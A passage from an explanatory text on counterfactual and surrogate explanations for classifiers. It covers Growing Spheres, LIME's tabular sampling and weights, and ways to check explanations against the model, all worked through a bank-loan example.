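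Some features should not change at all, so the search in *CARLA* leaves them out. The other features then have to change more. If the bank held the refused applicant's income fixed, the nearest approval would be 0.348 away instead of 0.216, with the debt ratio 0.33 lower and years in job 0.11 higher.

Holding features fixed does not help when two features can change only together. Duong and colleagues checked whether counterfactuals for the census data obeyed two rules. Nobody could become younger, and nobody could gain education without getting older. Depending on the classifier, 70% or 76% of the Growing Spheres counterfactuals passed. The refused applicant had the same kind of problem when his new job raised his income but reset his years in the job to zero.

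### The original experiments

Laugel and colleagues tried the method on news articles and handwritten digits. The 39,644 articles came from the website Mashable and were described by 58 numerical features, such as the number of words in the title. The classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted whether people had shared an article more than 1,400 times. It was not very good, with an AUC of 0.70, meaning it ranked a random popular article above a random unpopular one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

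Growing Spheres was run on all 11,893 articles in the test set, and the features in each explanation were counted. Repeating the experiment in 2018 with the same settings gave slightly different results.

| | 2017 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Longest explanation | 17 features | 20 features |
| 80% of explanations had | 9 features or fewer | 10 features or fewer |
| Explanations with 5 features or fewer | 30% | 40% |

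They do not explain the difference, but training the forest again could easily have caused it.

Laugel and colleagues conclude that the explanations are sparse, and the explanations are short compared with 58 features. But the experiment included no other method, and nobody checked whether shorter explanations existed. The loan example suggests that they often would, since the algorithm returns two or three changes there when one is enough. Some of the changes listed in the experiment may also have been unnecessary. An officer with a queue of applications may not find a list of nine changes easy to read.

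One of the example tables in the 2017 and 2018 versions presumably contains an editing mistake, because both give the same two falls in shares for different articles. In the 2017 version, the second example is an article about unpaid internships that the forest predicted would be popular. To change that prediction to unpopular, two of its features would have to fall by 911 and 3,557 shares, and its subjectivity score by 0.03. The 2018 version gives the same two falls for an article about shops that accept bitcoin, with the rate of positive words as the third entry.

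For the digits, the researchers used 11,800 images of 8s and 9s with 784 pixels each. The classifier, a support vector machine with an AUC of 0.98, was far more accurate than the forest. No explanation for the 3,528 test images changed more than 62 pixels, or 7.9% of the picture.

In 2018, Laugel and colleagues explained in more detail why the counterfactuals did not look like real digits. The changed pixels were scattered across the image, and those in the bottom left did not form a line and were not dark enough.

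An inaccurate boundary is one possible reason for the scattered pixels, but a random search in 784 dimensions would also produce them. The second step can also leave in place changes that the classifier does not need. A simple test would be to reset the odd pixels one at a time and see whether the class changes. The researchers do not report doing this.

Even a perfect search might not have produced a convincing 8, because the function that Growing Spheres minimizes does not reward a case for looking like real data. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is essentially how researchers create adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet the classifier labels them differently. They think that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original.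 Growing Spheres does not test whether its counterfactuals come from a possible world.

### Following the slope

Growing Spheres tries directions at random because it has only the classifier's verdict to go on. If the model also provides a score that varies smoothly, the search can follow the slope. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance from the original case. The search starts at a random point and moves step by step in the direction that reduces the sum. If the score is still too far from y′, the method raises λ (lambda) to give the first term more weight, and the search continues.

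Their distance d is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature usually varies. This favours larger changes to a few features, whereas a squared distance would favour small changes to all of them. In the loan example, the three features vary equally and income changes the score most per unit. The ideal answer, which Growing Spheres missed, is therefore to raise income by just over 0.275 and leave the other two features unchanged.

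This search does not work directly on models such as random forests, whose output changes in jumps and so has no slope to follow. It can also get stuck at a local minimum, a point that no small step improves even though there are better ones elsewhere, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, called stability a major concern with this approach. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports that better settings improved the results, but that one dataset remained difficult.

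Growing Spheres was more reliable than a gradient search when Pawelczyk and colleagues ran both on a neural network trained on census data. It found a counterfactual in every case and took 0.01 seconds on average, while the gradient search succeeded in half the cases and took 15.72 seconds. With a simpler model, or with credit data, both methods always succeeded and were fast. Growing Spheres explanations averaged between 3.8 and 6.6 unnecessary changes. The version tested may not have reset any features to their original values, since *CARLA* describes only the sampling step of the method.

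Duong and colleagues found that Growing Spheres succeeded every time on four datasets and two classifiers, while the gradient search succeeded in 91% to 94% of cases. The gradient search was faster on three of the four datasets. It is hard to know how much to trust these results because the paper also reports statistically significant differences in success between methods that both scored 100.00%.

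LIME's weights can also guide the search for a counterfactual. Pawelczyk and colleagues fitted LIME to the neural networks and gave its weights to a method designed for linear models. This produced a counterfactual for only 28% of the census cases and 7% of the credit cases. LIME accounts for only part of the low success rate, since the same method succeeded in just 52% and 39% of cases when the model was linear.

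### Fewer calls, likelier cases and ranges

A bank that rents its model from another company and pays for each prediction cannot afford millions of calls. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, designed a search for this situation. After each call, the algorithm updates its estimate of where the boundary runs and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then chooses the next point to try by the expected improvement on the best counterfactual so far. Like Growing Spheres, it needs only the model's predicted class, but it uses the results from earlier points instead of starting afresh in each layer.

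Other researchers have tried to make the counterfactuals more realistic. *FACE* (2019) looks for counterfactuals that lie among many real cases and that the applicant can reach by a path through similarly dense regions. In the version that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, the counterfactual is always a real case from the dataset. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) grows the spheres in a compressed representation of the data, which a neural network learns first. The search samples points around the case in this representation and converts them back into ordinary features. Unlike Growing Spheres, both methods need access to data.

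The spheres are also useful for other purposes, such as deciding where to fit a local surrogate. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) addresses the risk that a counterfactual will stop working when the bank retrains its model. Its method starts from an existing counterfactual, then halves and grows spheres in much the same way until it finds a counterfactual that should also hold for the changed model.

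All of these searches return single points. An interval counterfactual instead gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and so describes a region of approved cases. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues compared the two kinds in a user study, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), and credited the idea of intervals to Maragno and colleagues (2024).

For the refused applicant, one such explanation would be an income of at least 0.65 and a debt ratio of at most 0.40, with any number of years in the job. The lowest score in that region is 0.05, so the model approves everyone in it. From this explanation, the applicant would have known he could change jobs as long as the new one paid at least 85,000. But he would have to change more, because the nearest point in the region is 0.29 away from him and the nearest approval is only 0.22 away.

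## Producing a local surrogate with LIME

While Growing Spheres looks for one nearby approval, LIME runs the model on thousands of generated applicants and fits a local surrogate to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g imitates the classifier f near the case x. For linear surrogates it is a weighted sum of squared errors over the generated cases z:

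L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The weight πₓ(z) is larger for cases closer to x. The classifier takes z as input, while the surrogate takes z′, a simplified version that people can read, such as a record of which words a text contains.

The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. In the original paper, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so an explanation has at most K entries. This limit makes an exact solution impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then fit their weights by least squares.

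The original LIME paper focuses on text and images, and the version for tabular data comes from the LIME software package. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) set out the tabular version's default steps and derive the weights it returns.

### The default procedure for tabular data

LIME first cuts each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training cases. Applicants in the loan example are spread evenly, so the bin edges are at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The refused applicant at (0.40, 0.55, 0.30) is in the second bin for income, the third for debt ratio and the second for years in job. His income bin runs from 45,000 to 70,000 a year.

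LIME then generates 5,000 applicants. For each feature separately, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the edges of the bin. The distribution's mean and spread come from the training data in that bin.

Each generated applicant also gets a code z with one digit per feature (this is the z′ of the formula above). The digit is 1 if the applicant is in the same bin as the refused applicant and 0 if not. The refused applicant's own code is therefore (1, 1, 1), and a generated applicant's weight is

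exp(−‖1 − z‖² / 2ν²)

Here ‖1 − z‖² is just the number of features on which the two applicants are in different bins. The bandwidth ν (nu) controls how fast the weight falls as that number rises. With three features, the package sets it to about 1.30. Three of the generated applicants might look like this:

| Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Code | Weight | Score | Distance from the refused applicant |
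|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | −1.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.41 | −0.54 | 0.14 |

The applicant in the last row is the closest to the refused applicant but has the lowest weight, because all three of his values are just across a bin edge. Garreau and von Luxburg note that a case can be near in ordinary distance and still count as far away.

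The default weighting is not very local either. A generated case that shares no bin with the original gets a weight of 0.41, however many features there are, because the default bandwidth grows with the number of features. In the loan example, about 42% of the generated applicants share no bin with the refused one, and they account for a third of the total weight, while those who share all three bins account for 3%.

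Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the codes and scores by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is so small compared with 5,000 samples that Garreau and von Luxburg found virtually no difference from ordinary least squares. The documentation of LIME gives a default limit of ten features, so the officer would see all three:

| Entry in the explanation | Weight |
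|---|---|
| Income between 0.25 and 0.50 | −0.67 |
| Debt ratio between 0.50 and 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Years in job between 0.25 and 0.50 | −0.17 |

This takes 5,000 calls to the model. The Growing Spheres searches on the same applicant, with 10,000 points per round, take at least 30,000. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop.

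### Where the samples come from

Published descriptions of LIME differ on where it samples. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the binned procedure above. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes sampling from a Gaussian centred on the case, and other accounts describe one centred on the average of the training data.

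All three descriptions fit some setting of the package, as its source code, *lime tabular*, shows.

| Setting | How LIME draws numerical features |
|---|---|
| Binning on (the default) | A random bin, then a value within the bin |
| Binning off | A Gaussian centred on the training average |
| Binning off and `sample_around_instance` on | A Gaussian centred on the case |

The code ignores `sample_around_instance` while binning is on, so someone who turns on only that option to make the explanation more local gets the same samples as before.

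With the default setting, LIME would generate the same applicants for every decision the bank explains, apart from random variation. Only their codes and weights depend on the case. This is global sampling with a mild local weighting, so Poyiadzi and colleagues' description does not fit the default. They may have meant LIME without bins, which researchers often use in comparisons.

A smaller disagreement is that Garreau and von Luxburg assume every bin is equally likely, whereas the code draws each bin as often as it occurs in the training data. For quartiles, the two are nearly the same unless many cases share a value. If half of the bank's applicants had no debt, for example, the bins could not each hold a quarter of the applicants.

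According to *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), LIME clips the Gaussian at the bin edges instead of truncating it. Clipping would put some values exactly on the edges, but it would not change the mean of each bin or the weights in the loan example.

For d features, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the bandwidth as √(0.75d), an earlier paper by the same two researchers gives it as 0.75d, and the code uses 0.75√d. For the loan model, these formulas give 1.50, 2.25 and 1.30.

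Other software also changes the defaults. KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* turns binning off unless the user asks for it. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the bandwidth to 25. With three binned features, a generated applicant who shares no bin with the refused one would then have a weight of 0.998, so the weighting would have almost no effect. The name "LIME" in a paper or a supplier's report is therefore not enough for anyone to reproduce the explanation.

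Turning binning off also changes what the weights mean. LIME then fits the surrogate to the feature values divided by their standard deviations. For the loan model, the weights would be about +1.15 for income, −0.87 for debt ratio and +0.29 for years in job. Dividing these by the standard deviation, 0.29 for each feature, gives the model's own weights of +4, −3 and +1. The officer's list in the first section came from a surrogate of this kind.

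For a linear model, unbinned weights are easier to use because they are the true slopes. Sokol and colleagues are less favorable to them, arguing that much of LIME's locality comes from comparing each sample's bins with those of the case. Without bins, they write, only the distance weights and sampling around the case keep the explanation local, and the sampling does this less well because the Gaussian takes its width from the whole training set.

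One remedy is to sample closer to the case, which SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* mentions as an alternative to sampling widely and weighting afterwards. In 2018, Laugel and colleagues proposed a version that uses Growing Spheres to find the nearest case in the other class and then samples uniformly in a ball around it. This makes it clear which part of the boundary the surrogate describes, but Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how large the ball should be. Sokol and colleagues object that the experiments compared this method with a version of LIME without its bins, and so do not show that it improves on the default.

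LIME draws each feature independently in every version. If applicants with long service tend to earn more, the generated applicants will not reflect that pattern, so the surrogate will partly describe the model's predictions for unrealistic applicants.

### Working out the weights

Garreau and von Luxburg's main theorem gives an explicit formula for the values that LIME's weights approach as the number of samples grows. With some algebra, the formula for a feature's weight reduces to the average model output over generated cases in the same bin as the original for that feature, minus the average over all the other generated cases. Both averages use the distance weights.

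LIME draws the features independently, and its distance weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the 0/1 codes stay uncorrelated after weighting. Least squares therefore gives each feature the same coefficient it would have if it were the only feature in the regression.

For the loan score, the comparison becomes simpler still. Take income. The generated applicants who share the refused man's income bin have, on average, the same debt ratios and years in job as those who don't, so these features cancel. What remains is 4 times the difference in average income. The three other income bins all have the same distance factor, so the bandwidth cancels as well. The same argument works for any linear model, where feature j has slope λⱼ:

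weight of feature j = λⱼ × (mean of its own bin − mean of the other bins)

The means of the four bins are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. For the second bin, the mean of the others is (0.125 + 0.625 + 0.875) / 3 ≈ 0.542, and for the third it is (0.125 + 0.375 + 0.875) / 3 ≈ 0.458. This gives:

- Income: 4 × (0.375 − 0.542) ≈ −0.67
- Debt ratio: −3 × (0.625 − 0.458) ≈ −0.50
- Years in job: 1 × (0.375 − 0.542) ≈ −0.17

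With 5,000 samples, a single run would typically miss each figure by about 0.04.

The weights are proportional to the model's slopes, which Garreau and von Luxburg count in LIME's favour. But the multiplier depends on the bin and can be negative. The model's slope for income is positive, yet income's weight here is negative because the applicant's income bin is lower than the average of the others.

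The applicant's exact income does not appear in the formula. In the table below, only income varies, while debt ratio stays at 0.55 and years in job at 0.30.

| Income | Yearly amount | LIME's weight for income | Increase needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40,000 | −2.00 | 0.475 |
| 0.26 | 46,000 | −0.67 | 0.415 |
| 0.49 | 69,000 | −0.67 | 0.185 |
| 0.51 | 71,000 | +0.67 | 0.165 |

The applicants on 46,000 and 69,000 get the same explanation, although one needs more than twice the raise the other does. The applicant on 40,000 is only a little worse off than the one on 46,000, but his income weight is three times as large. Between 69,000 and 71,000 the weight changes sign, so income switches from counting against the applicant to counting for him. The model's score rises steadily through all these points, by 0.4 for every extra 0.1 of income.

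Garreau and von Luxburg show that this holds for every model. Two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two nearly identical cases on either side of a bin edge can get quite different ones. They suggest that these jumps may explain some of the instability other researchers had observed in LIME. A bank could at least check whether an applicant is close to a bin edge before anyone interprets the sign of a weight.

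The surrogate also cannot match how the model's scores vary within a bin. It gives every applicant who shares the refused man's three bins a score of −1.35, while the model's scores for them range from −2.35 to −0.35.

### Score, probability or verdict

So far the surrogate has imitated the score s, but by default LIME explains a probability. In classification mode, the package stops with an error if the classifier does not supply a probability for every class. To explain the score, the bank's technical team would have to use regression mode, which accepts any single number.

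Suppose the bank converts the score into a probability of approval with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The refused applicant's score of −1.10 becomes 25%. Ribeiro and colleagues also allow f to be a plain yes or no, which here means 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The weights for the three outputs, worked out from the same theorem at the package's default bandwidth, are:

| Output explained | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job |
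|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.67 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| Probability | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Verdict | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

The features rank in the same order in each row, but their relative weights differ. Income has about 1.3 times the weight of the debt ratio for the score and about twice its weight for the verdict.

The score is additive, so a given rise in income always adds the same amount to it, but the effect on the probability depends on the applicant's starting score. The logistic curve is steep near a score of 0 and almost flat far from it, so the same rise changes the probability a lot for an applicant near the boundary and very little for one who is almost certain to be refused. LIME averages over both kinds of applicant, in proportions that depend on the bandwidth. The simple formula for linear models therefore no longer applies, even though the decision boundary is still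 a plane.

An officer can read a probability weight of −0.15 as 15 percentage points, while she can't interpret a score weight of −0.67 unless she knows how scores are distributed. But probability weights also depend on how confident the model is. Multiplying every score by 10 would leave all the decisions unchanged, yet it would make the score weights ten times as large and bring the probability weights close to those in the verdict row.

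For a model that adds up its features, the score seems the better choice, because the weight of each feature then depends on that feature alone. If only probabilities are available, taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), would recover the score in this example. The officer needs to know which output the team chose.

She also needs to know which class the weights refer to. By default, the package explains class 1. If the bank had used 1 to mean "refuse", every sign in the probability row would be reversed.

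### When a feature disappears

LIME can give no weight to a feature that the model depends on heavily. For a linear model, this happens when the feature's mean in the case's bin equals its mean across the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this result with a linear model of ten features and training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. The features had clear weights with four bins, but with five bins all ten weights were close to zero for the same case, because it was now in the middle bin on every feature.

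The same thing would happen to the refused applicant's debt ratio. With five bins, 0.55 is in the middle one, from 0.4 to 0.6. The mean in that bin is 0.5, the same as the mean across the other four, so the weight is −3 × 0 = 0. The officer would see no effect from the debt ratio, although it lowers the applicant's score by 1.65. With ten bins, which the package offers, the weight would be −0.17, a third of its value with four bins.

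The default of four bins has no middle bin, so it avoids the problem when the data are evenly spread, but with skewed data the means can still balance by chance.

The bandwidth can also make features disappear, but Garreau and von Luxburg's two papers differ on this because they analyse different versions of LIME. The default version measures distance by counting bins, and the bandwidth then has no effect on the weights LIME produces when explaining a linear model, as derived above. For other models it can matter a good deal. When Garreau and von Luxburg used a range of bandwidths to explain a model trained on the Wine dataset, the weight of one feature changed sign, so it was zero at some bandwidth in between.

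The earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), weights the samples by their ordinary distance from the case and assumes Gaussian training data. In that version, even a linear model's features can get zero weight at certain bandwidths. At a small bandwidth, the samples with the most weight are centred on the case. As the bandwidth grows, their centre moves towards the average of the training data. If the centre passes the midpoint of the case's bin on the way, the feature's weight is zero at the bandwidth where the two coincide.

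A very small bandwidth does not solve the problem, because in either version nearly all of the sample weight then goes to samples in the same bins as the case. Those samples all have the same code, so the surrogate has no variation to fit and its weights all shrink to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths and consider the default satisfactory. Large bandwidths make the surrogate's weights more stable, but they also move LIME further from its stated aim of describing the model near one case.

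### Unused features and decision trees

LIME gives any feature that the model ignores a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for any bounded model, not only linear ones. This is an advantage over Growing Spheres, which could include the irrelevant application date in its answer. LIME would give the date a weight within a few hundredths of zero.

They also prove that if a model is the sum of two others, each weight in its explanation is the sum of the corresponding weights in theirs. A small change to the model can therefore change the explanation only slightly, and the explanation of a random forest is the average of its trees' explanations.

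In their analysis, LIME did worst on single trees. A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes and gives every case in a box the same output. Suppose one of the bank's trees adds a point for applicants who earn between 45,000 and 70,000 and have a debt ratio below 0.25, and adds nothing for anyone else. The refused applicant's income is in that range, but his debt ratio is 0.55, so he does not get the point, and he could not get it by changing his income alone.

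LIME nevertheless gives his income range a weight of +0.23, because some of the generated applicants in that range have low debts and get the point, while none outside it do. The weight correctly describes the average over the generated applicants, but it is misleading about this man because the tree's output doesn't change around him.

Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact with a tree trained on a surface that was flat except for one bump. LIME still gave the first feature a large weight for two cases far from the bump, because they lined up with the bump along one axis. They expect the artefact to be less visible with many features, since fewer cases then line up, and suggest a distance measure that accounts for more than shared bins. Credit models often have many features, but many are also built from trees, so a bank should not assume the problem is negligible.

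The theorem does not cover cases outside the range of the training data, such as an applicant who earns more than anyone in the bank's records, or the step that picks a few features for display. For three features and four bins, it guarantees the result only with hundreds of trillions of samples, while LIME uses 5,000. This requirement seems far too cautious in practice. With 5,000 samples and linear models of 10 and 20 features, the average weights over 100 runs matched the formula.

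### Reading a weight

Sokol and colleagues explain that if a feature of the case lies between 2 and 7, its default LIME weight shows whether being in that range has a positive or negative effect compared with being outside it. The officer could read the first line of her explanation as "Generated applicants who earn between 45,000 and 70,000 score 0.67 lower, on average, than those who earn less or more."

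Readers can easily miss that the comparison group includes people who earn less than the applicant, such as those on 30,000, as well as people who earn more, such as those on 110,000. The income weight is negative because more of the other bins are above the applicant's than below it.

KernelSHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, instead compares each of the applicant's values with the average for that feature. For a linear model, it gives each feature its slope times that difference. For the refused applicant, this would be −0.40 for income, −0.15 for debt ratio and −0.20 for years in job. Both methods describe the same model correctly, even though LIME ranks debt ratio second and KernelSHAP ranks it last.

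Poyiadzi and colleagues show LIME and KernelSHAP giving conflicting explanations of one random forest prediction on census data. They blame the methods' designers for not defining what each explanation is for, so practitioners have no way to choose between the two. They give the example of a customer refused credit, who may want to know how he differs from similar customers who were accepted, but LIME's weights do not show this.

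People may still read the weights as instructions. An applicant who sees "income between 45,000 and 70,000: −0.67" might conclude that he should get out of that range, but the weight does not predict how doing so would change his score. Taking a job at 40,000 would lower his score by 0.80, from −1.10 to −1.90. Moving up to 80,000 would raise it by 0.80, and the model would still refuse him.

Positive weights can mislead in the same way. The smallest single change that would get the applicant on 71,000 approved is a rise in income of just over 0.165, or about 16,500 a year. If he changed only his debt ratio, it would have to fall by more than 0.22. But he would see weights of +0.67 for income, −0.50 for debt ratio and −0.17 for years in job, and would naturally think that his income was fine and his debts were the problem.

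## Checking the explanation against the model

The bank's technical team can check either kind of explanation against the classifier before an officer reads it. Most checks need only more calls to the model. The fastest can run on every explanation, while the slower ones make more sense on a sample of past cases.

### Running the counterfactual again

A counterfactual is valid if the model puts it in the other class, so the team first runs it through the model again. Growing Spheres only returns points that the classifier has already put in that class, so a failure usually comes from something that happened after the search. Suppose the search finds that an income of 0.676, or 87,600 a year, would get a refused applicant approved, but the bank's system rounds this down to 87,000. At 87,000, the model gives the applicant a score of −0.02 and refuses them. The team should therefore test the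 values as the officer will read them rather than as the search stored them.

Next, the team measures how far the counterfactual is from the case and how many features it changes. Both numbers are hard to judge without a comparison. The altered applicant at (0.57, 0.42, 0.34) is 0.218 away, and because the loan model is linear, we know that nobody closer than 0.216 would be approved. With a real model the minimum is unknown, but the team can repeat the search with new random points and try changing each feature on its own. Here, trying each feature shows that the applicant doesn't need all three changes.

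Plausibility is harder to check because it depends on the data as well as the model. If the bank also recorded age, a search might return a 24-year-old with 12 years in the same job. Both values are common, so checking each feature's range would miss the implausible combination. A better check compares the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real applicant with the usual distance between real applicants. This works less well as the number of features grows, because the nearest case becomes almost as distant as the farthest (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical stability indices for LIME*).

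### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

A valid, nearby counterfactual can still lie in a small pocket where the classifier approves people for no good reason. In an example from *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), a random forest trained on measurements of iris flowers assigned one class to a small square inside the region of another. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) names overfitting and excessive generalisation as possible causes of such pockets.

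Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path leads from it to a real training case without crossing the decision boundary. The classifier must have correctly put that training case in the same class as the counterfactual. Since nobody can check every point on a path, they accept a chain of points in the same class, each less than a small distance ε from the next.

Their test starts with a ball around the case being explained, extending to the nearest training case that the classifier correctly puts in the other class. The researchers fill the ball with random points, keep those that the classifier puts in the other class, and group those linked by chains of points. Points in the same group as that training case are justified. Other groups may connect to training cases further out, so they sample successive layers until each group either reaches one or stops growing.

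They then checked the counterfactuals that Growing Spheres returned in the riskier cases, where more than a quarter of the counterfactuals in the ball were unjustified.

| Data and classifier | Cases with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Growing Spheres results that were justified, riskier cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 63% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 67% |
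| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 93% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% |

A case counts towards the 81% for recidivism if even one point in the ball is unjustified. Even among the riskier cases in that dataset, Growing Spheres returned an unjustified counterfactual only 6% of the time. LORE, a method that tries to change few features, did better on every dataset. Laugel and colleagues suggest that this is because its counterfactuals lie further from the case and so are less likely to fall in small pockets.

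Every approved point in the loan model passes this test. The approved region is all in one piece, so a path within it connects any approved point to any real applicant whom the model correctly approved. Even points in empty corners of the cube pass, so a justified counterfactual may still be implausible. The test is worth running on a tree-based model, although it needs the training data and can miss small pockets if it samples too few points.

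Laugel and colleagues argue that explaining a diagnosis without basing the explanation on existing medical cases would be useless to a physician, or even dangerous. That seems right for someone who wants a comparison with real patients. But an unjustified counterfactual is still true of the classifier, and a developer who finds one has found a fault in the model.

### Fidelity in a stated neighbourhood

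A good first check is to compare the surrogate's output with the model's on the explained case, because a surrogate that is wrong there is suspect. This check is not enough on its own, since the surrogate is meant to approximate the model across a whole region. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, made this comparison for an iris example from a LIME tutorial. In about 20% of explanations, the surrogate's output differed from the random forest's probability by more than 0.4. LIME does not display the surrogate's output beside its weights, so a user would not notice the difference.

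The usual summary of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant. For the refused applicant, LIME's default surrogate has an R² of about 0.08 on its weighted samples. The surrogate's weights are correct averages, but most of the variation in the score is between the other bins, which it treats as one. Its highest possible score is about −0.02, so, apart from sampling noise, it would refuse every applicant in the cube. A surrogate fitted to the score without bins would have an R² of 1.

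Real models fall in between. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in census data. The median R² was 0.545 without bins and about 0.62 with them. Without bins, about a fifth of the explanations had an R² below 0.5.

R² depends on the points LIME happens to generate, many of which are far from the case. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a measure with an explicit neighbourhood:

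LocalFid(x, g) = Acc (f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)), over points xᵢ in Vₓ

Here f is the classifier, g is the surrogate and Vₓ is a ball around the case x. Acc can be any measure of agreement, and they use the AUC, with the classes f predicts taken as the right answers. They draw the points evenly from the ball after fitting the surrogate, so the choice of ball does not affect the explanation. They state the ball's radius as a fraction of the distance from x to the farthest case in the dataset.

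The radius must be large enough for the ball to include approved applicants, because the AUC is undefined without them. It is set as a fraction of the distance to the farthest possible applicant, who is about 1.07 away from the refused one, so a radius of 0.05 means a distance of 0.054. The model refuses everyone in that ball. A radius of 0.2 also falls just short, reaching 0.215 when the boundary is 0.216 away. If the team used the share of matching verdicts instead of the AUC, a surrogate that always predicted "refuse" would score 100% in either ball. Laugel and colleagues leave the problem of a radius too small to reach the boundary for future work.

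*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the radius affects the explanation. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to a neural network around a single case, drawing 500 separate samples at each radius. As the radius grew, accuracy generally fell, and the weight of one of the two features changed from negative to positive. They recommend that users examine a range of radii instead of looking for a single correct one. A bank that receives a fidelity score from a supplier should at least ask which radius it applies to.

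### Why LIME can report global influences

Laugel and colleagues designed LocalFid because they suspected that LIME did not describe the part of the boundary near the case. They distinguish global features, which affect predictions across the dataset, from local features, which affect them only in a small region. In a decision tree, the features near the root tend to be global, and those used only near the leaves are more local.

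LIME can understate the effect of a feature that matters only near the case, because it samples widely and its weighting is mild. Suppose the bank's model counted years in job, with a weight of +1, only for people who earn between 50,000 and 80,000. The refused applicant earns 60,000, so his years in job get the full weight of +1. LIME without bins, fitted to the score, would give a slope of only about +0.5, because about half of the weight in its sample belongs to people outside that range.

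Laugel and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the half-moons data, which form two interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest and used LIME to draw a straight boundary for each of three cases. LIME's lines had similar slopes and seemed to follow the overall shape of the data, even though the classifier's real boundary ran in different directions near the three cases. LocalFid was also worse in small balls than in large ones, whereas a local explanation should ideally do better in small ones.

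In another example, a smaller bandwidth made LIME's line more local, but not local enough. The researchers think a surrogate needs training points from both sides of the boundary, and sampling near the case does not guarantee this.

### Local Surrogate

Their alternative, mentioned earlier, is Local Surrogate. It finds a nearby point in the other class using only the first step of Growing Spheres, samples evenly in a ball around that point, and fits a linear surrogate to the classes the classifier gives the samples.

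For the refused applicant, the ball would be centred near (0.57, 0.42, 0.34). About half of the points in it would be approvals, and the surrogate's weights for income, debt ratio and years in job would be in the ratio 4 : −3 : 1, the same as the model's. However, the explanation would describe the model at the boundary rather than at the applicant's position. This makes no difference for a linear model, but for someone far from a curved boundary, the model's behaviour in the two places could differ a lot.

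Laugel and colleagues compared Local Surrogate with default LIME and with a version of LIME whose bandwidth they reduced and tuned for each dataset. They explained random forests on the half-moons data and on four public datasets, from which they kept only the numerical features. The table gives the average LocalFid over each test set.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, tuned bandwidth | Local Surrogate |
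|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The caption of the original table gives a radius of 0.05 for all the datasets, but the text gives 0.2 for the half-moons and 0.05 for the four public datasets. So the credit and news scores were measured at 0.05, and only the radius for the half-moons row is uncertain.

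LIME's score of 0.67 on the credit data is poor, since guessing would score 0.5. Its scores there also varied more from case to case than Local Surrogate's, with a standard deviation of 0.21 against 0.12. Tuning the bandwidth helped very little, which supports the claim that the problem is where LIME samples.

The comparison favours Local Surrogate somewhat. LocalFid measures how well a surrogate separates the two classes, which Local Surrogate is trained to do, whereas LIME is trained to match probabilities. Laugel and colleagues write that Growing Spheres, with suitable settings, is guaranteed to find one of the closest boundary points. This is doubtful for the news data, where the earlier calculation for 58 features suggested that the search would stop nearly twice as far away as necessary. Local Surrogate still did much better than LIME on that dataset, so it may not need the closest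 point.

### Comparing distances to the boundary

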